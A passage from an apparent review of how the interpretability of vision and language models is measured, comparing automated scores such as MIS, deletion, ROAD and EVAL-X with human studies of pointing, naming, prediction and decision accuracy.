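p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α controls how quickly p moves away from 0.5. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the others, while q⁻ has 0.4 and 0.5. The term in braces is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, which favours the correct answer. If the similarities carry no information, the term is 0 and p is 0.5. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit. The researchers set α, the only adjustable number, using human results for 5% of the units.

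Across units, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with people's success. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because of chance variation among the 30 answers per unit. The correlation of 0.98 across models is less impressive than it sounds. It covers 14 conditions, because two of the nine models appear in several settings, and any harder setting would lower both scores. An older similarity measure also reached 0.98 across models, despite reaching only about 0.5 across units.

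Zimmermann and colleagues then made predictions about untested units. From each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and gave the task to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. Most of the scores in this report have not been shown to predict human performance in this way.

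They then computed the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 image models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The score also varied with the type and width of the layers, so the correlation could be due to differences in how more accurate models are built rather than to accuracy itself.

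Following one network through training avoids that problem because the architecture and data stay the same. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and computed the MIS after each epoch. The score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then fell for the rest of training while accuracy kept improving, so it does not simply follow accuracy. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as the colour blue, which makes a fish more likely, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

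The MIS was above chance even before training, apparently because many units of the untrained network respond to colour. A description such as "blue pictures" can be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. The same is true of random language models, whose features often respond to a single word. The human data used to check the MIS covered only fully trained networks, so the peak after one epoch is only a prediction about human performance.

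### A different result from a different similarity score

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, report almost the opposite trend. They find that wider and more accurate networks tend to have more specialised units with a single meaning, and that these units more closely match the concepts a person would consider valid for the task. One of their scores, clarity, is the average similarity between all pairs of the images that activate a unit most, measured with a model such as CLIP.

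One of their examples suggests how accuracy could raise such a score. They compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained for longer and more accurate than the other. The less accurate version had a unit for mop-like textures, which it used to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The more accurate version had a unit specific to the Komondor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 images activate each unit most. For the mop unit, 15 show dogs and 15 show mops, with a similarity of 0.8 between images of the same kind and 0.4 between a dog and a mop. Of the 435 pairs, 210 are of the same kind, so the unit's clarity is (210 × 0.8 + 225 × 0.4) / 435, or about 0.59. The Komondor unit, with 30 dogs, scores 0.8. But a person could understand "things that look like a mop" as easily as "Komondors". The Komondor unit scores higher because it is specific to one class,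 which also helps the network separate the classes.

This does not fully explain the disagreement, since the MIS also uses image similarity and should benefit from specialised units too. The choice of layers may explain part of it. The MIS results average over nearly all layers of each network, whereas Dreyer and colleagues checked the match with valid concepts in the layer just before the output, where units should be most specific to classes.

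### Choosing by elimination

The MIS copies the two-image task, including any flaw in it. Colin and colleagues point out that participants can solve a trial by working out what the unit does not respond to. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two photographs does too, a participant can infer that the other is the right answer without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure how often this works, they repeated the task for two networks from the nine-model comparison, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones that ranked in the middle of the 50,000 photographs. These carried almost no information about what strongly activates the unit. The weakly activating images stayed the same. If only the strongly activating images mattered, participants should have scored 50%.

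| Network | Original task | With uninformative examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

Both results in the middle column are significantly above 50%, with 62 participants for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32. The starting point is also higher for ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's starting point and conclude that the ranking reverses, making ViT-B/32 easier to understand than ResNet-50.

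Subtraction is only one way to correct for the difference in baselines. A network with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, and one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. Dividing each network's gain by its maximum possible gain, a common correction for guessing, gives nearly equal results: 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32. The control shows that a three-point difference on this task is not evidence of which network is easier to understand, but it does not establish the opposite ranking.

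Eliminating the wrong answer arguably requires some knowledge of the unit. A participant who learns that corn produces the lowest activation can use that fact to make predictions. But it would be little help in finding out which images the unit detects, which is usually the purpose of looking at a unit.

### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They tested six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches and process them together. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four are general-purpose models, often called foundation models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All the models are similar in size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

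A single unit often responds to unrelated things, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final representation and tested the autoencoder's features instead of individual units. To select comparable features, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph and model, they chose the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier trained on that model's representation. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, compared with the 84 units in the earlier study. A pilot had shown that testing more features makes a model's average more stable than testing each feature more often.

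In both tasks, participants saw a synthetic image that activates a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph that marks where the feature is active. In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the naming task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis uses about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

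The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is smaller than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

For example, if a feature is active in only a small part of the photograph, 80% of the pixels may have below-average activation, so m is 0.8. A click on a pixel with higher activation than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one with higher activation than 40% scores 0.25.

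Colin and colleagues call this scale chance-anchored because a click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5. But the average score for random clicks still depends on the shape of the heatmap. Every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely for a random click, so the expected score is 0.75 − m/2, where m is the share of pixels below the average. This is 0.5 if m is 0.5, but only 0.35 if m is 0.8. This random-click baseline is lower for concentrated features, so it can't explain why models with such features did well.

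The naming task is scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the feature, measured as the average CLIP similarity between the description and small crops from the nine photographs where the feature is most active. Descriptions paired with crops from a different feature average 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

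| Model | Training | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
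| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The models ranked similarly on both tasks, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to one task.

The size of ViT-B's lead is less certain because it depends on how the heatmaps are drawn. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. DINOv3 scored 72.4 and CLIP 72.2. Colin and colleagues describe the broad order as preserved, and SigLIP and DINOv2 did remain last, but ViT-S, the smaller label-trained model, fell from second place to fourth with 69.2.

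### Legibility and capability

The researchers compared these scores with each model's performance on ImageNet classification, segmentation (labelling every part of a scene), and perceptual grouping (telling which parts of an image belong to the same object). They also looked at several other properties of the representations. The table gives the correlations across the six models.

| Property of the model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
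|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of the features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Match with coarse human similarity judgements | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Match with fine human similarity judgements | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

None of the correlations with performance is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that legibility and capability are uncorrelated. Six models are too few to show this. Under the test their p-values imply, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant. A rough 95% interval for the correlation between pointing and ImageNet accuracy runs from −0.93 to 0.55, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relation, no relation, or a moderate positive one.

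A strong positive relation looks unlikely for classification and segmentation, where all six estimates are negative. The nine-model comparison and the MIS results for 835 models also suggest this. For perceptual grouping, the interval is so wide (about −0.77 to 0.85 for pointing) that it rules out almost nothing. The negative values may also reflect training more than capability. The two label-trained models were among the easiest to understand and had lower ImageNet accuracy than the foundation models, and two such points out of six can produce a negative correlation on their own.

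Comparing models of equal accuracy is more informative. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but people scored roughly 8 points higher at pointing to CLIP's features than to the other two models' features. With the alternative heatmaps, CLIP still led DINOv2 by about 7 points and SigLIP by about 14. So people can find one model easier to understand than another even when the two perform equally well on ImageNet.

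The accuracy in this comparison is that of a probe, so a linear classifier can separate the classes about equally well in all three models. The measure S may still differ between them, but the study does not report it.

These human results do not support the positive relation that Shen and colleagues found between accuracy and their Inherent Interpretability Score. But the two studies tested different networks and measured different things, and most of Shen and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing networks within the same family. The human study has only one such pair, ViT-S and ViT-B. People pointed more accurately to the features of ViT-B, the larger model, but described both models' features about equally well.

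### Concentrated features and human categories

Locality was the best predictor of legibility. Colin and colleagues measure it with the Hoyer index, which for a heatmap x with n pixels is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if a feature is equally active everywhere and 1 if it is active in a single pixel. People find a concentrated feature easier, probably because a heatmap that marks only a dog's ear shows them what to look for, while one that covers half the picture leaves them guessing which part matters.

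But some of this correlation may come from the measurements. The same heatmap method measured each feature's locality, produced the heatmaps that participants saw, and determined whether their clicks were right. In the naming task, CLIP compares descriptions with small crops around the point of highest activation. A crop can contain all of a concentrated feature but only part of a diffuse one, so an equally good description of the diffuse feature could score lower.

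*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found that how well people understand a unit is only weakly linked to how concentrated its activation is, and not meaningfully linked to how rarely it is active. This older study tested individual units on the two-image task and used other measures of concentration, so it does not directly contradict the newer finding. But it suggests that locality separates these six models better than it would separate the features within one of them.

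The researchers cite DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features. People pointed to its features more accurately than to those of its predecessor, DINOv2 (79.6 against 71.0), although their descriptions were hardly more plausible. This fits the idea that training for locality improves legibility. However, the two models also differ in other ways, so only an experiment that changes the locality objective alone could confirm it.

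The other predictor was how closely a model matches people's judgements of similarity. Features were more legible in models that matched people on coarse comparisons between very different things, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. Matching people on fine comparisons between similar things, such as two species of butterfly, made no clear difference.

These correlations are less certain than their p-values suggest. An exact test for rankings of six models requires a correlation of about 0.89, not 0.81. The values for locality with pointing and plausibility pass this stricter test, but those for coarse similarity do not. A second dataset of coarse judgements gave lower correlations, between 0.60 and 0.71. The researchers also tested several dozen correlations, and a few of that many will usually look significant by chance. They add that locality and coarse similarity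 may be correlated in these six models, in which case the data can't show which of the two matters.

### Why class labels may still affect the result

The design could favour models trained on class labels, even though none of the formulas includes accuracy. It tests only the features that matter most for recognising ImageNet classes. ViT-S and ViT-B learned their representations for this task, so their most important features may correspond closely to whole objects with familiar names. The foundation models also learned about many things that ImageNet doesn't label, so the test may have left out some of their most understandable features.

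This selection ensures that the researchers compare features that have similar roles and affect the models' decisions. A random sample would have included many features that hardly matter. But the result applies to the features a model uses for ImageNet classes, and it could be different for features important to another task, such as reading text in images.

Labels could also raise pointing scores through people's habit of clicking on the main object. A participant who ignores the explanation and does this will do well whenever the feature responds to that object. If features respond to the main object more often in label-trained models, those models will get higher pointing scores without being easier to understand. The formula for the clicks doesn't correct for this. Having people click on the photographs without seeing any explanation would reveal how large the effect is. The experiment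 with grey squares included a similar comparison group, who saw no reference images.

In the naming task, another model scores whether a description is good. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stand-in for checking descriptions against the tested model itself, which nobody can currently do reliably for these networks. They repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images and text. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models each time and SigLIP stayed last, but the order in between changed. CLIP ranked third when CLIP itself did the scoring and fifth when BLIP did.

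Agreement among the judges makes it unlikely that one model's peculiarities produced the main result, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the judges share. Models of this kind learn from captions, which mostly name objects, so they may all score "a turtle" higher than a correct description of a texture or a spatial pattern. ViT-B also came first on agreement between participants, a check that doesn't involve images. But people who all see a turtle will agree on "turtle" even if the feature responds only to the pattern on its shell.

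### Confidence and legibility

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average of 3.68 out of 5, but the model came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

For almost every model in the nine-model comparison, people who saw natural reference images tended to be right more often when they felt sure. Confidence can therefore help separate correct answers from incorrect ones about the same model but still fail to show which model people understand better. A study that asked only how well participants thought they understood the features would have ranked DINOv2 first.

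## Comparing machine scores of explanations with how much they help people

People who use a classifier usually want to know why it gave a particular answer, and they rarely look at its units or features. The most common explanation is a heat map, which marks the pixels or words that mattered most. Researchers mostly judge heat maps with scores computed from the model's accuracy or confidence. A few teams have also tested the same heat maps on people, which shows whether the machine scores predict how much an explanation helps.

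### Deleting and keeping pixels

For a photograph that a network labels "lion", the usual test has three steps.

1. Rank the pixels by the importance that the heat map gives them.
2. Replace the most important ones with a fixed colour such as grey, a few per cent at a time.
3. After each step, record the network's confidence in "lion", or its accuracy over many photographs.

If the curve falls quickly, the heat map has highlighted pixels the network relied on. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so a low score is good. The insertion score starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a high score is good. Researchers use both scores to measure faithfulness, which here means how well the heat map reflects what the network used. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a full list of a network's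 parameters would be entirely faithful but far too complex for anyone to understand.

Photographs with grey holes also look unlike anything in the network's training data, so its confidence may fall for that reason alone. ROAR (Remove and Retrain) deals with this by training a new classifier on the images with holes, but the new classifier can learn to recognise classes from the holes themselves.

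Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map marks the object, and the test greys it out. The retrained classifier then predicts the side from the position of the grey area. Its accuracy stays high, so the heat map gets a bad deletion score.

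They describe the general case with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after deletion, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask reveals about the class beyond what x′ already shows. Grey holes make the mask easy to see in x′, so the third term is close to zero and doesn't cancel the second.

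Rong and colleagues tested how much masks reveal in practice by training a network on the black-and-white masks alone, without any pixel values from the photographs. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The most revealing masks came from a version of Integrated Gradients that averages results over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel as the image fades in from a blank one.

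A revealing mask keeps accuracy high whichever pixels the test removes, so a method that produces such masks should score badly when the test removes the most important pixels first and well when it removes the least important first. As expected, the version of Integrated Gradients with the most revealing masks ranked worst of the four under the first order and best under the second. Across all eight heat-map methods in the study, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.01.

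Rong and colleagues then filled the holes less conspicuously. They estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours, weighting the four direct ones by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each, and added a little noise. The correlation between the two orders rose to 0.61. With this filling, retraining hardly changed the rankings, so they dropped the retraining and called the resulting method ROAD (Remove and Debias). Evaluating one heat-map method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

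*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids holes in another way, by restoring pixels instead of removing them. It starts from images with a planted trigger that makes the network give a particular answer, then replaces the pixels that the heat map marks with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. The mask should therefore reveal almost nothing about the class.

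*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a heat-map method and evaluates it with the standard insertion and deletion scores, ROAD, and three measures of whether the heat map falls on the object. It presents the agreement among these scores as evidence of faithfulness. Programs compute all of these scores, so their agreement doesn't show whether the heat maps help anyone.

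### Selectors that encode the answer

The leak is worse when a network learns to produce the explanations. In some methods, a selector network takes the whole image and selects a few pixels, and a predictor network predicts the class from those pixels. The two train together, and the selector learns to pick whichever pixels make the predictor accurate.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) applied one such method, L2X, to handwritten digits in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel out of 784. The brightness of one pixel carries very little information about a digit, but its position can serve as a code. The selector recognises the digit and picks a position to represent it, and the predictor learns which digit each position represents. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best solution when the input fully determines the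 class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and training penalises every additional pixel.

A classifier retrained on the selected pixels, as in ROAR, could learn the code too, so retraining would not expose it. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections of pixels, keeping each pixel with probability one half. Because random selections contain no code, the evaluator can learn only from the pixel values.

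| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The first three methods train the selector and the predictor together. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues propose as a remedy, trains its predictor on random selections. EVAL-X is also trained this way, so one would expect REAL-X to do well in the last column.

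Better evidence comes from two radiologists, who ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the regions each method marked were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). REAL-X also scored highest on EVAL-X, the machine score, but the other three were in the opposite order, with accuracies of 54.0% for L2X, 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X. These differences are too small to mean much with 300 test images, so EVAL-X doesn't usefully rank those three. The radiologists only judged the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether REAL-X would improve their diagnoses.

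Joint training can also hide an important part of a decision. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, heart scans matter most, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The selector can mark only the scan or only the X-ray, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from that choice. The prediction is accurate, but a doctor reading the explanation would not see that the troponin result mattered.

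The same thing happens with text. Many language models have an attention layer, which gives each word a weight that people often read as its importance. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every film review and trained a model to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The model could attend only to these tokens and the first five words of the review. In one version of the model, "A" received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews, and the other three tokens received 93.4% in negative ones. The rest of the model could therefore classify a review by whether the weight was on "A" or on the other three tokens, which Bai and colleagues call a combinatorial shortcut.

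They tested two remedies. One first trains the rest of the model with random attention weights so that it can't rely on a code. The other weights each training example by P(y) / P(y | m), where y is the class and m the attention pattern, so examples count for less if their pattern predicts their class. In the same version of the model, the meaningless tokens then received between 6.5% and 20.6% of the attention.

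Bai and colleagues also applied the remedies to L2X, using a version whose selector is given the answer of the model it explains. They gave that model only the ten words the selector picked from each film review and checked whether its answer stayed the same. It did for 48.8% of reviews without a remedy, and for 97.1% and 94.3% with the two remedies. They describe this as better interpretability. The result shows that the words support the model's answer, but a selector given that answer can pick supporting words from a mixed review even if other words influenced the model more.

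### Measuring the same explanations both ways

Biessmann and Refiano compared a machine score with human performance on the same masked images. They reported the experiment in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) and, more briefly, in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021). The 62 participants looked at faces and chose "happy", "angry" or "I don't know". They first saw only the 5% of pixels rated most important in a heat map, and this share rose in ten steps to 60%. The machine score was the accuracy of an emotion-recognition network on the same images.

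People did best with guided backpropagation, second best with layer-wise relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel changes the output. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Ranking the methods by the network's accuracy gave no clear order, and the plain gradient sometimes came first. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that the human and machine measures are not correlated, but they report rankings rather than a correlation coefficient, which would mean little with only three methods.

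The network was also very weak. According to the longer report, it recognised 47% of the angry faces and 67% of the happy ones, or about 59% of all 114 faces, while always answering "happy" would have been right for 60.5%. The accuracy of such a network is a poor measure of any heat map, so the study doesn't show how a machine score based on a good classifier would have done.

The human measure is also limited, because participants named the emotion rather than the network's answer. A heat map that traced the outlines of whatever face was shown would have helped them regardless of what the network relied on. The study measures how recognisable the marked pixels are, which is only part of understanding the network.

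Colin, Fel and colleagues tested understanding more directly, with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the network's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heat maps. The usefulness score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without heat maps, averaged over the three rounds, so a score above 1 means the heat maps helped. The three tasks involved a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, one that distinguished two families of leaves, and one that often confused two kinds of fox.

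| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted 84.1% of the husky network's answers in the last round, compared with 62.9% without heat maps. No method helped with the foxes. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies but tied for most useful for leaves, so a single score per method could not predict its usefulness for every task.

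Colin, Fel and colleagues computed the deletion score for each method and task. They describe its relation to usefulness as weak and possibly negative, but don't give a coefficient. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the husky and leaf tasks. None of the heat maps helped in the fox task, so the comparison in effect covers only six methods in two tasks. These results are enough to doubt that a better deletion score makes a heat map more useful, but too few to establish that a better score makes it less useful.

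Visual similarity between the marked regions of the two classes was a much better predictor of how much the heat maps helped. Colin, Fel and colleagues used a program to estimate, for each method, how similar these regions would look to a person. The heat maps helped less when the estimated similarity was higher. A heat map can show that the network relied on a fox's ears, but if both kinds of fox have similar ears, the viewer still doesn't know what to look for. How visibly the classes differ can therefore affect human results as well as machine scores. But the three tasks also differed in other ways, so the similarity may not be the cause.

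Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 laypeople whether a network's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with that label. The machine scores measured whether the heat map fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object.

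For Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, the three machine scores had correlations of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22 with people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for the other heat-map method on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the machine scores are poor predictors of how well people do.

The true relation may be somewhat stronger than the measured correlations. Some combinations of photograph and explanation had only two viewers, so the human accuracy for a single photograph depends heavily on chance, which weakens any correlation. The correlations also cover only photographs that the network labelled correctly, so they don't show whether a well-placed heat map helps people notice the network's errors.

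Nguyen and colleagues included a null model, a heat map from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier. On a mixture of ordinary and deliberately manipulated ImageNet photographs, people who saw this map were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM and 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. Grad-CAM's information about the network therefore gave people no clear advantage on this task. People who saw similar training photographs did better, at 76.1%.

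### Recognising wrong predictions

A heat map can show what a network did without showing whether its answer is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 participants to test whether people could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They compared two kinds of heat map, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two models that match parts of a photograph to stored examples, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

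In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the class names to stop people from relying on what they already knew. The table gives the results for bird photographs.

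| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four, model correct | Right choice out of four, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions. With Grad-CAM, they believed correct predictions only about five percentage points more often than wrong ones. A study that used only correct predictions would have made it look as if the explanations convinced people for good reason.

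Kim and colleagues also asked participants to pick the class that the network had predicted. When the network was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM heat maps identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, but identified the correct class only 26.4% of the time. The heat maps helped them somewhat to tell what the network had chosen, but hardly helped them notice that it was mistaken. By the definition of legibility used here, identifying the prediction counts as partial success, but someone deciding whether to trust the network needs to notice its mistakes.

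The two example-based models base their explanations on similarity, but people often didn't see it. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings was 0.06. For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues also found a near-zero correlation between how well the heat maps covered the object and how confident people were in the predictions, which agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' result.

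### The accuracy of a person with a model

Many studies judge explanations by how accurate people are when a model helps them. This accuracy depends on the model as well as the explanation. Let p be the share of the model's predictions that are correct, a the share of correct predictions that a person accepts, and r the share of wrong ones that they reject. The person's accuracy in judging the predictions is then

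p · a + (1 − p) · r

In the agreement task with Grad-CAM, people correctly judged 72.4% of the model's correct predictions (a = 0.724) and 32.8% of its wrong ones (r = 0.328). At these rates, they would judge 52.6% of all predictions correctly if the model were right half the time, and 68.4% if it were right 90% of the time, although they understood it no better. Someone who accepted every prediction without looking would be right 50% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second.

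Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier research. In one study they list, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help from a model that explained its answers. But the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in studies of loans, medical risk and house prices.

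Their own experiments, with 1,626 participants, separated these effects. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They selected the questions so that the model was about as accurate as an average person, which meant that copying it would not be the best strategy. For beer reviews, the results were:

- a person alone, 82%
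- the model alone, 84%
- a person who saw the model's answer and confidence, 89%
- a person who also saw highlighted words that explained the answer, 88%

The last group did six percentage points better than people working alone, but the third group's results show that the model's answer and confidence were enough to produce that gain. Both groups also did better than the model alone, so people contributed something too. Explanations, including those written by a person, brought no significant improvement in any of the three tasks.

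Even the comparison between the last two groups can mislead if the explanations only make people accept more of the model's predictions, right or wrong. If people accept an extra share d of both the correct and the wrong predictions, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1) · d, where p is the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 84% of the time, accepting five percentage points more of each raises people's accuracy by 3.4 points, although the explanations haven't helped them tell which predictions are right. If the model is right half the time, their accuracy stays the same, and if it is right less often, their accuracy falls.

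Bansal and colleagues therefore also looked at correct and incorrect recommendations separately. Explaining the model's answer generally made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but about five points more accurate on book reviews. The model's mistakes on book reviews were easier to spot, which may have taught participants to rely on it less.

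Persuasion may also explain part of an odd result from Nguyen and colleagues. When they weighted their results to match the usual mix of ImageNet photographs, where most labels are correct, people with heat maps were right up to 88.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence. But in the mix participants actually saw, about two thirds of the labels were wrong, and Grad-CAM gave almost no improvement. People who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, which helps when most labels are correct and hurts when most are wrong. Persuasion can't explain the whole result, though, because people who saw the map that ignores the classifier tended to reject more labels and still did well on the usual mix.

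### Proxy tasks and ratings

A test that measures understanding well may still fail to predict whether an explanation improves decisions. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that proxy tasks, such as guessing the model's answer, can lead to different conclusions about explanations than actual decision-making tasks, and that people's ratings can also mislead. In their nutrition task, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 75% of the time.

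Proxy tasks can still be useful for measuring legibility, but a good decision also requires knowledge of the subject. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is why laypeople working with the network did better than a simple confidence threshold on ImageNet but mostly worse on dog breeds.

Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to how well they did. In the beer study, participants who saw explanations written by a person were more likely to call the model's help useful than those who saw only its confidence (70% compared with 57%), but they were not significantly more accurate. In the bird and object studies, participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered the rating to 3.5 when they learned how they had done. They still preferred a model with explanations, and on average would switch to one without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate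 for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

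## Asking people to predict the model

People who understand a model should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes, so many researchers ask participants what the model will answer. This comes closer to measuring legibility than testing how well people do a task with the model's help, but without some precautions, prediction scores still rise with the model's accuracy.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

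In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and predicts the model's output. For example, they predict whether the network will label a new photograph "lion". In counterfactual simulation, they see a photograph with the network's label and predict the label after a particular change, such as replacing the dry grass with snow. Someone who knows that the network relies on grass can get this right, even though the animal is the same.

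In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used Doshi-Velez and Kim's harder version of the prediction task. Participants tried to flip a model's answer about a wine or a mushroom by changing one attribute as little as possible.

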